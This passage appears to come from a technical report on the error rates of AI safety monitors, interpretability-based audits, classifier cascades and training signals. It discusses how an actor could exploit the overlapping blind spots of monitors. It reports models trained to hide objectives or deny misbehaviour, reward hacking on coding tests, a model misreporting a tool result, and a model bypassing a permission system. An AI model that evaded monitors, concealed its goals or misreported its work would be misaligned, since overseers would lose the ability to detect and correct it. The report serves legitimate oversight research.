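### Tools that fail for different reasons

A second tool helps most when it fails for a different reason. In the clinical study, a rule-based checker detected 71% of faults and a majority vote among language-model judges detected 87%. If their misses were independent, the two together would catch 1 − 0.29 × 0.13, or 96%. They caught 97%, so their misses seem to have had few causes in common.

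How the verdicts are combined also matters. On the questions about Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). A majority vote discards the correct answer when most of the models share a mistake. Weighting the votes doesn't solve this. Kohli found that better methods of combining judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when those methods could use the correct answers.

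For detecting rare harms, it usually makes more sense to flag a case if either tool does. However correlated their errors are, the combination can't miss more of any subgroup than the better of the two tools does. If Gemini 2.5 Flash ran alongside the standard attention probe, the pair would miss at most 6.1% of long attacks, even though the probe alone misses 87.9%. But the false alarms can add up. Each tool wrongly flags 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, so the pair could wrongly flag up to 0.6%.

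When an actor chooses its acts, whether two tools' gaps overlap at all matters more than how much they overlap on average. Two tools that each miss 5% of acts would both miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, 1.2% if the errors had a correlation of r = 0.2, and 2.9% at r = 0.56. A smaller overlap is harder to find and offers fewer useful acts, but if the actor knows where it is and can use it, both tools will miss every act. Two monitors built from similar language models give the actor more opportunity to do this than a monitor and a probe.

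Different tools can also depend on the same infrastructure. Blocked requests hampered GPT-6.1 Sol as a text monitor, and they also affected the two Claude models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried. Even if these models judge transcripts differently, none of them can judge a transcript that a safety filter blocks.

### Random checks

An actor can exploit a known gap in a random check only if it can predict which cases will be checked. Suppose reviewers read a random 10% of transcripts in full, whether or not a tool has flagged them, and recognise every bad act. Each act then has a 10% chance of being caught, whichever transcript it is in. The chance that three acts in separate transcripts all escape is 0.9³, or about 73%. With 29 such acts, the chance of catching at least one reaches 95%.

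Compared with leaving a fixed gap, reviewing transcripts at random helps a lot against an actor that misbehaves often, but only a little against one that misbehaves once. It also takes a lot of work when the misbehavior is rare. If 100 transcripts in a million are deceptive, reviewers would have to read 100,000 to find about ten of them.

The reviewers' errors lower these figures. If they recognise only 60% of bad acts, each act has a 6% chance of being caught, and three bad acts all escape 83% of the time. If the reviewer is a language model similar to the monitor, it may miss the same acts the monitor missed, in which case the random check adds almost nothing. Human reviewers can't detect a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

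Random checks also help measure errors, because they sample the cases that occur, including kinds nobody thought to list. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to estimate how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share. The answers don't have to be perfect. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 1% to 10% of their examples, the estimated correlation stayed between 0.208 and 0.226. But a sample collected before an actor changes its behaviour reflects the old behaviour, so the checks have to continue as long as the tool is in use.

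## How many false leads can an audit absorb?

In an audit, the auditor takes leads from the tool's readings and tests them with other methods. If a reading is wrong, the auditor loses the time it takes to test and reject the lead, so an audit can still find a real problem when false leads far outnumber true ones. If an audit finds nothing, its conclusion is less certain, because it depends on how many real problems the search would have missed.

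### When a lead is worth checking

Let p be the chance that a lead is true, V the value of confirming a true one and c the cost of a check. Checking pays on average if

p × V > c.

The audit therefore breaks even at a precision of c / V, which allows up to V / c − 1 false leads for every true one.

If a tool produces 20 leads, of which 2 are true, and each takes a day to check, the auditor spends 20 days finding two problems, or ten days per problem. Ten days is worth spending to find a fault in the training data of a model about to be released, but probably not to find a harmless quirk.

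False leads can cause misses by using up an auditor's limited time. If the auditor checks the 20 leads in random order, the first true one will come up on the seventh check on average. The chance of finding at least one true lead is 45% with time for only five checks and 76% with time for ten.

The checks can also be wrong. If a check confirms 90% of true leads and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, the 20 leads produce an average of 1.8 true findings and 0.9 false ones, a precision of 67%. Wrongly confirming only 1% of false leads would raise precision to 91% with the same tool. This works only if the check and the tool fail for different reasons.

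Some checks now take very little effort. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and looks for the cause by editing the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

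An investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments costs $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, not counting fees for running the model under study. At $2 a check, a finding worth $1,000 would justify up to 499 false leads. But the method works only if the behaviour occurs often (in at least 30% of responses in this case) and an edit to the prompt can remove its cause. Tracing a behaviour to training data can take far more work, and there may be no test for a claim about what a model believed.

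### Two leads from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a broad alignment assessment. During the pre-release audit, researchers used NLAs to investigate two odd behaviours.

In the first case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. NLA descriptions of one transcript mentioned Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", an obvious possible cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. Because the descriptions mentioned the language so early and persistently, the researchers suspected that some fine-tuning prompts had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language. Training on such pairs would have taught the model to guess a user's native language from faint clues.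 The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

The second behaviour, found in automated tests, was that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one case, a rigged calculation tool returned 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The system prompt said that users could not see tool outputs, but it also told the model to report results accurately. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool.

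The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result.

| Claim | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The word "vodka" did not cause the switch to Russian | Replace the word | Supported |
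| Mismatched training pairs caused the language switching | Look for such pairs in the training data | Pairs found |
| The model computed 491 before calling the tool | Attribution graph | Supported |
| The model relied more on its own answer than on the tool's | Attribution graph | Supported |
| The model did not plan to deceive the user | Where deception appears in the NLA descriptions | No independent check |

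The first four claims no longer depend on the NLA. The mismatched pairs exist regardless of how many false statements the NLA's descriptions contained, although retraining the model without those pairs would be a stronger test of whether they caused the problem. The last claim still depends on the NLA, so the NLA's error rate matters for that claim.

Two successes don't show how many leads were false, or that the auditors needed an NLA to find the true ones. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models whose training predates the NLA paper. They asked each model ten times for five possible explanations. For the misreported result, both models gave the published explanation as their first guess every time. For the language switching, it was among the first three guesses in all ten of Claude Opus 4.1's attempts and six of Claude Opus 4.5's.

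The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can usually produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. If they are right, auditors usually have a true lead and need a tool to help them decide which leads to check first. The order matters a great deal if each check means retraining a model, but little if a check costs $2.

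### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. The model does whatever it predicts will score highly with a reward model, the system that grades responses during training.

The model's training text included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. They ranged from a harmless preference for chocolate in recipes to a dangerous aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

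The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it showed a bias such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two researchers had adjusted until Opus's verdicts matched their own on 22 reports.

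With an NLA but no training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. If runs are independent, a 12% success rate gives a 92% chance of at least one correct report in 20 runs, and a 3% rate gives 46%. But at the 12% rate, 17 or 18 of the 20 reports would miss the objective, so the auditor would need a way to recognise the two or three correct ones. This is close to the earlier example of 20 leads with 2 true ones.

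Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. The SAEs surfaced features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. Each of these features could be accurate and still not give the auditor the answer.

The NLA gave no benefit when the auditor could search only the pretraining text, because searching for "reward model" led to the invented study almost immediately. Its usefulness also depended on the layer. The researchers read one just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often produced text about specific biases but not about reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read, so the success rate could be lower in practice.

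### Do accurate tools improve an auditor's conclusions?

An accurate reading helps only if the auditor recognises its importance and follows it up. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained not to confess it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, so a successful report could contain nine false leads.

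| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all sampled the model's text in unusual ways. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

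Models steered toward honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the auditing agent spent its time investigating those admissions. Petri's summaries had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the model directly roughly a third as often as agents without them, and in half of the runs with summaries, the agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. The loss c from a lead therefore has to include the work it displaces, which may have been more productive.

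Agents also failed to use accurate evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. An SAE produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were a good lead, but the agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The gap isn't universal. On one model, SAEs raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also fairly weak by current standards.

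A stronger model did not benefit from interpretability tools in the CHIVE study either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the model's behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.814 with only the transcript, and 0.808 to 0.812 when it also had an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations). GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the NLA.

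The readings did contain some information. A judge model found a clue supporting the proposed cause in the NLA descriptions for 47% of the edits that changed behaviour and 30% of those that did not. If an auditor with 20 leads, 2 of them true, kept only the leads with such a clue, about six would remain. Precision would rise from 10% to 15%, but the auditor would lose more than half of the true leads. Most of this information was already in the transcript. When Karvonen and colleagues added the clues to predictions based on the transcript alone, AUROC rose by only 0.001.

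The results may differ from those of the hidden-objective audit because training a model to have a strange objective can leave concepts in its activations that appear nowhere in the prompt. These concepts stand out in an NLA's descriptions. Naturally occurring behaviours often depend on a detail in the prompt, such as a parameter name, which an auditor can see without any tool. Only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour had descriptions that identified such a detail as the cause.

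### Why finding nothing proves little

To confirm a problem, an auditor needs one true lead and a reliable check. To give a model a clean bill of health, the auditor needs to know that the audit would probably have found a problem if there had been one. That probability is the audit's recall, r. If q is the probability of a hidden problem before the audit, the probability after an audit that finds nothing is

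q × (1 − r) / (q × (1 − r) + 1 − q),

assuming that the checks never confirm a problem in a sound model. The table starts from q = 10% and borrows success rates from the two sets of experiments.

| Audit | Recall | Probability of a problem if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Invented strong audit | 90% | 1.1% |
| AuditBench, easiest type of model | 51.3% | 5.1% |
| AuditBench, hardest type of model | 22.2% | 8.0% |
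| Hidden-objective audit with an NLA, no training data | 15% | 8.6% |
| Hidden-objective audit without an NLA | 3% | 9.7% |

In the last three rows, an audit that finds nothing hardly changes the probability. The NLA makes a positive finding five times as likely, but finding nothing with it is almost no evidence of safety. The figures in the AuditBench rows are also optimistic, because they assume the auditor checks all ten guesses and recognises the right one.

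Repeating the audit helps if its misses are random. With a recall of 22.2%, the chance that ten independent runs all miss a problem is about 8%. But some problems are consistently harder to find. In AuditBench, the agent with no extra tools identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. More runs won't reveal a problem that the audit's methods can't detect.

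Nobody knows an audit's recall on a real model. Planted behaviours give the best available estimate, but Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they may be easier to find than behaviours that arise by accident. If recall could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, the probability that the model has a problem after an audit finds nothing could be anything from 10% down to 1.1%. An auditor can still make a narrower claim, for example that the same procedure found nine in ten planted behaviours of a certain kind and found none of that kind in this model.

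### Leads that fit the auditor's expectations

False leads do little harm only if the auditor is willing to drop them. Critics can reasonably object that auditors will pursue readings that match their suspicions and explain away the rest, and a tool that produces many vague readings gives them plenty to choose from.

In the hidden-objective audit, agents with access to all the training data did worse than agents with only the pretraining text, even though both had access to the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to the agents' strong expectation that misalignment comes from the later stages of training. The agents mostly searched data from those stages and overlooked the documents that would have given them the answer.

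One response is to test auditors blind, as in an earlier auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues describe. Four teams of people investigated a model without being told its hidden objective, and three of them found it. This shows that people can reach a correct conclusion without being given it in advance. But a team that knows it is playing an auditing game expects to find a problem, so the result doesn't show how often it would report one in an ordinary model.

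Auditors can measure how often they report a hidden objective that isn't there by including control models, which have nothing planted in them. If they report a hidden objective in 8 of 10 altered models and 4 of 10 controls, a report only doubles the odds that the objective is real. AuditBench can't provide this comparison because every model its agents investigated had a planted behaviour.

Another useful control is an auditor without the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues warn in *Pando* that apparent gains from reading a model's internals may come from questioning the model well, and that many evaluations don't rule this out. AuditBench and CHIVE both include this control, so they could show that several tools added nothing.

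The auditor can also state in advance what would refute a hypothesis. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds this step into HYVE, an agent that studies what individual components of a model do. Before each experiment, HYVE writes down its prediction, the procedure and the results that would support or refute the hypothesis. CHIVE chooses a yes-or-no question about the behaviour before running any experiments and uses that question throughout.

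Setting criteria in advance doesn't remove the multiple comparisons problem, because HYVE proposes a new hypothesis whenever a test refutes the last one. If each test wrongly supports 5% of false hypotheses, an auditor who tests 14 false ones has a 51% chance of seeing at least one pass. Auditors therefore need to report how many hypotheses they tested, including the ones that failed.

### What system cards report

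A system card is a developer's report on a new model and its test results. In its cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses interpretability tools on questions such as whether a model secretly recognised a test. These questions have no known answer, so researchers can't directly calculate an error rate for the readings. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most of the examples in the two cards come with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

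In a summary of the CHIVE study from August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues write that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone. Readers therefore can't tell how much evidence the tool contributed. The admission is frank, since three of the four researchers work at Anthropic and the fourth did the research in its fellowship programme.

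Karvonen and colleagues also point out that claims about a model's beliefs often imply something about its behaviour. According to one recent card, a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought the bypass illegitimate, and a description of its activations can't show that. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations, though they concede that a clean test is often hard to design.

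## What error rates can a deployed monitor afford?

An auditor can check a false lead and drop it, but a monitor runs on every conversation, and each false alarm interrupts a user, takes up a reviewer's time or uses computing power. The tolerable false positive rate (FPR) depends mostly on what a flag triggers. It may have to stay below 0.05% if a small team reviews the flags by hand, but 5% or even 20% can be acceptable if a flag only sends the conversation to a second model.

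### How many flags can people review?

Suppose a service handles N transcripts a day and its staff can review R of them. With a base rate of b, a recall of r and an FPR of f, the monitor raises N × (b × r + (1 − b) × f) flags. The staff can keep up only if

f ≤ (R / N − b × r) / (1 − b).

With a million transcripts and 500 reviews a day, R / N is 0.05%, so the FPR has to stay below 0.05%. Correct flags take up reviews too. If 100 of the transcripts are harmful and the monitor catches 80, only 420 reviews are left for false alarms, and the limit falls to 0.042%.

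A monitor that raises more flags than staff can read can leave most of the harmful transcripts it catches unread. At a loose threshold, a monitor might catch 95 of the 100 harmful transcripts with an FPR of 1%, which produces about 10,100 flags. Staff who read 500 of these at random would find about five harmful transcripts. At a stricter threshold, the monitor might catch only 40, but with an FPR of 0.046% it would raise 500 flags, so staff could read them all and find all 40.

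The staff could also read the 500 highest-scoring transcripts each day. This keeps the workload fixed, but the threshold changes with the traffic. On a day when thousands of people ask harmless questions about a computer virus in the news, those questions could push real attacks out of the top 500.

Many monitors are far from meeting this limit. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes probes on Llama 3.3 70B that flag conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at an FPR of 1% the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. In the example, an FPR of 1% would produce up to 10,000 false alarms a day, 20 times what the staff can review. High-stakes conversations may also be common, in which case the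 correct flags alone could exceed the staff's capacity.

### When is a flag worth acting on?

An operator with enough reviewers still has to decide which cases justify a response. Let p be the probability that a transcript is harmful, F the cost of acting on a harmless one and M the cost of missing a harmful one. Acting costs (1 − p) × F on average, and doing nothing costs p × M, so acting is cheaper when

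p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should act on any transcript with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. This threshold applies if acting on a harmful transcript prevents all of the harm and has no downside.

A probe's score usually can't be used as p, because many probes train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, a score of 0.99 that is perfectly calibrated for the training mix corresponds to a p of just under 1%, slightly below the example's threshold.

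The rule also applies to each transcript separately, so a monitor with good average precision may still flag cases that aren't worth acting on. Lowering the threshold raises recall by Δr and the FPR by Δf, and it pays only if

b × Δr × M > (1 − b) × Δf × F.

Results from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* show how much this trade-off can cost. The researchers at Google DeepMind chose their probes and thresholds under two sets of weights, one of which counted missed attacks five times as heavily as the other. These are the results for the redesigned attention probe that they selected for further tests:

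| Weight on missed attacks | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 16.7% | 39.4% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% |

If one prompt in 10,000 is a short attack and the rest are ordinary coding prompts, the heavier weight catches about eight more attacks per million prompts and causes about 4,900 more false alarms. It is therefore worth using only if missing one attack is worse than raising about 600 false alarms.

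The weights also changed which monitor looked best. Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text had a lower overall error than the probe with the heavier weight (2.0% against 2.6%), but a higher one with the lighter weight (1.3% against 0.9%). The language model gave only a yes or a no, so the researchers couldn't adjust its threshold to suit the new weights.

### Two stages

An operator can meet a strict limit by having a second tool check the flags before a person sees them. In two-stage monitoring, also called a cascade, a probe scores every transcript and passes the suspicious ones to a language model. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed. The language model needs much more computation per transcript, but it reads only a small share of the traffic.

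Suppose each stage wrongly flags 2% of harmless transcripts. Out of a million, the probe sends 20,000 to the language model, which flags 2% of those, or 400. The combined FPR is 0.04%, which leaves 100 of the 500 reviews for correct flags. Either stage alone would raise 20,000 false alarms.

This calculation holds only if the two tools' false alarms are independent, meaning that the language model wrongly flags just 2% of the harmless transcripts that the probe flagged. Those transcripts may be much harder than average. If the false alarms have a correlation of r, the share of harmless transcripts that both tools flag is 0.02² + r × 0.02 × 0.98.

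| Correlation of false alarms | Share of the probe's false alarms that the language model also flags | Combined FPR | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.04% | 400 |
| 0.005 | 2.5% | 0.05% | 498 |
| 0.05 | 6.9% | 0.14% | 1,380 |
| 0.2 | 21.6% | 0.43% | 4,320 |

A correlation of 0.005 between the two tools' false alarms uses up the whole review capacity, and mixed traffic can produce a higher one. The selected Gemini probe wrongly flags 6.7% of harmless security questions but only 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates are 14.1% and 0.3%. If security questions make up 1% of harmless traffic and coding prompts the rest, multiplying the tools' overall false alarm rates predicts 33 shared false alarms per million harmless prompts. But even if the tools' errors are independent within each kind of prompt, the true number is about 115.

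A cascade also loses some recall, because the second stage checks only the transcripts that the probe flags. If each stage catches 90% of harmful transcripts and their misses are independent, the cascade catches 81%. Operators can limit the loss by setting the probe's threshold low. The high-stakes study suggests that its probes could work as a first filter at an FPR of 20% to 40%, where they detect far more than 43% of cases.

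Published cascades differ in which cases they pass on. The Gemini cascade passes on only the prompts that score between two thresholds. In the high-stakes study, the language model reads a fixed share of conversations, those with scores closest to the median. That often gave the same accuracy with a half to a third of the compute, but half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell between the high-stakes conversations and the harmless ones. If only 1% of conversations were high-stakes, those near the median would nearly all be harmless, and the language model would read them instead of the suspicious ones with the highest scores.

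### Refusals on real traffic

The best public figures for a cascade on real traffic come from Anthropic, where Cunningham and colleagues built one to stop Claude from helping with weapons of mass destruction. A probe scores each exchange as Claude writes, and if the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55% on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

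When a monitor can stop a reply midway, a single token with an abnormally high score could block everything after it. To prevent this, the researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, and they apply a moving average when the probe is in use.

The system ran on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, meaning its decisions didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. On a million queries, that means about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. The 500 include any correct refusals, so the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%.

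The paper compares this figure with Anthropic's original system. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. The comparison overstates what the cascade achieved, because the versions in between had already brought the rate down:

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts |
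|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Putting a probe first cut the cascade's compute to about an eighth, but refusals rose slightly. The gain in security is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. Even if the two systems were equally vulnerable, testers would have about a 15% chance of finding one or none in the final system.

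### Short prompts, long prompts and conversations

The Gemini probes' task was harder in one respect, because requests for help with a cyberattack look much like ordinary security work. The probes process the prompt before Gemini 2.5 Flash answers. Their training set had only 3,175 examples. None were long, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly harmless code.

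How a probe combines its token scores largely determines what happens when a threshold set on short prompts meets a long one.

| Probe | How it combines token scores | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Standard attention | Weighted average of all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
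| MultiMax, 20 heads | Sum of the highest scores from 20 separate scorers | 1.12% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Redesigned attention (selected) | Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Standard attention, also trained on long prompts | Weighted average of all tokens | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The MultiMax probe avoids the dilution that makes averaging probes miss long attacks, but it flags four in five harmless long prompts because the highest of a million scores is likely to be high by chance. Some other MultiMax probes had far fewer false alarms. Averaging over short windows greatly reduces both problems. Training on long prompts also works but cost 22 times as much.

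None of the designs solved the problem with conversations, and some of the error rates measured on conversations are very rough. The selected probe's false positive rate of 11.5% on harmless multi-turn conversations about security seems to come from just 7 false alarms in 61 conversations, since every rate reported for that test is a multiple of 1/61.

The overall errors are uncertain too. The researchers trained each design from 100 random seeds and kept the version with the lowest validation error. A different 100 seeds could have produced a noticeably better or worse probe, which is the main reason the error bars are wide. One variant had a lower test error than the selected probe (2.50% against 2.64%), but the researchers didn't choose it because its error bars were far larger.

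Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. The redesigned probe beat the standard attention and linear probes in more than 99% of simulated repeats of the selection. A cascade also clearly costs much less than running Gemini on every prompt.

### Why thresholds drift

An operator sets a threshold by choosing a tolerable FPR and finding the score that this share of harmless test cases exceeds. If harmless traffic later scores higher on average, the same threshold produces more false alarms. The table assumes that harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread.

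| FPR when set | After the average rises by half a standard deviation | After it rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.05% | 0.26% | 1.1% |

When a monitor's scores rise, the false positive rate (FPR) grows by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. A rise of half a standard deviation multiplies an FPR of 1% by about three and an FPR of 0.05% by about five. At the stricter threshold, reviewers who expected 500 false alarms a day would get about 2,600.

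The staff would notice that increase, but drift in the other direction is easy to miss. If the number of flags falls by half, there may be fewer attacks, or the monitor may be missing more of them.

One remedy is to retrain the monitor on examples from the traffic it will face. The researchers trained the high-stakes probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on outside datasets, including medical notes and dialogues. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset clearly improved the probes' average AUROC. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model, although the researchers gave no language model the same extra training.

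Even those 32 examples may be hard to collect, because half of them were high-stakes. If 1% of an operator's traffic is high-stakes, finding 16 such conversations means checking about 1,600 random ones. Searching only the conversations the probe flags would be quicker but would leave out the kinds that the probe misses.

Another approach is to detect drift as it happens. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that uses only a safety classifier's scores, without labels. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions passes a threshold.

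Leong ran the monitor on four text classifiers and five kinds of shift, for 800 runs in all. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 examples of the new kind. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm only after the shift and raised none on a matching run without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the shift on average.

These were very large shifts, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation with subtler changes, the new kind of prompt had to make up 20% of the traffic before the monitor detected at least 80% of shifts. An alarm doesn't mean the classifier has become less accurate. In one condition, the software cut off long texts, leaving only harmless text in two thirds of the examples, and the monitor still raised an alarm in every run.

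The drift monitor's own threshold can also drift. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. The underlying classifier also had trouble with the mixture, scoring 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe.

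Even a well-calibrated drift monitor could raise too many alarms on a large service. It raised a false alarm on 2% to 9.5% of runs of 500 harmless prompts, depending on the classifier. A million transcripts a day make 2,000 such runs, so even the lowest rate would produce about 40 false alarms a day. An operator would have to check only a small sample of the traffic or set a much stricter threshold.

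### Blocking, escalating and logging

A flag can block a reply, send the transcript to a person or add it to a log for later study. The next table uses made-up costs, a base rate of one in 10,000 and a recall of 80% to show how the tolerable FPR depends on that choice. The last column gives the FPR at which the cost of false alarms equals the harm avoided.

| Response to a flag | Cost of each false alarm | Harm avoided by each correct flag | Break-even FPR |
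|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | 20 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Escalate to a person | 2 | 800 | 3.2% |
| Log for later study | 0.001 | 50 | No limit |

Escalating a transcript prevents slightly less harm than blocking it because the reviewer may arrive too late, but a false alarm does much less harm. If harm were the only consideration, the operator could accept an FPR of 3.2%. That would produce 32,000 false alarms in a million transcripts, but the staff can review only 500, which limits the FPR to about 0.04%. In this example, escalation needs a lower FPR than blocking, even though each false alarm does less harm.

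Blocking has no such capacity limit, but an FPR of 0.4% would still stop about 4,000 harmless replies a day, and the same people may have their replies blocked repeatedly. The selected Gemini probe's FPR on harmless security questions would give a security professional who asks 20 a day more than one false alarm a day on average. An operator who blocks replies therefore needs to know the FPR for the users most likely to trigger the monitor, as well as the average.

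In the example, logging costs so little that the operator could log every transcript. In practice, storage costs and privacy rules are likely to limit how many are logged. A low threshold is still useful for choosing which logged transcripts to study first, and a mistake at that stage wastes only a little of a researcher's time.

An operator can combine the three responses by setting several thresholds on the same probe, with a low one for logging, a higher one for calling a language model and the highest for blocking. Unlike a silent flag, a block immediately reveals to an attacker that a monitor has reacted, which makes it easier to reword the request and try again.

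## What error rates can a training signal afford?

A monitor's mistakes affect one transcript at a time, but if the same tool helps to train a model, its mistakes change how the model behaves, which can change how often the tool is wrong. Training can tolerate a lot of random error but much less systematic error, because the model becomes more likely to produce the bad outputs that the tool misses.

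### How a reading enters training

Developers can use a tool's reading in three main ways:

- **As a reward or penalty.** In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A probe's reading can raise or lower the score. Developers can also adjust the model's weights directly to lower the reading.
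- **As a filter.** Training leaves out whatever the tool flags. If 10% of a dataset is deceptive, a tool with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% reduces that to 1.2%.
- **As a label.** Some methods learn from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, and the reading helps to decide which one.

In reinforcement learning, filtering out bad responses is weaker than penalising them. If bad responses get more reward than good ones, any bad ones the filter misses keep their full reward, so the model still learns the bad behaviour, only more slowly.

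### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a flag costs a response c points, and the detector has a recall of r and an FPR of f. A bad response loses c × r points on average and a good one loses c × f, so the penalty favours the good response by

c × (r − f).

With c = 3, recall r = 70% and false positive rate (FPR) f = 10%, the difference is 1.8 points, compared with 3 for a perfect detector. Random errors therefore weaken the signal but don't reverse it as long as recall exceeds the FPR. This holds even if nearly all flags are false alarms, because the formula doesn't include the base rate. But if the model hardly ever produces the bad behaviour, training has few chances to penalise it.

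*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for training in which a fallible checker supplies the whole reward. In its mathematical model, the bad behaviour dies out if r − f is positive and takes over if it is negative. The size of r − f affects only the speed, so at r − f = 0.5 training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. When the researchers trained a small model to write Python code and added artificial errors to the rewards, its accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

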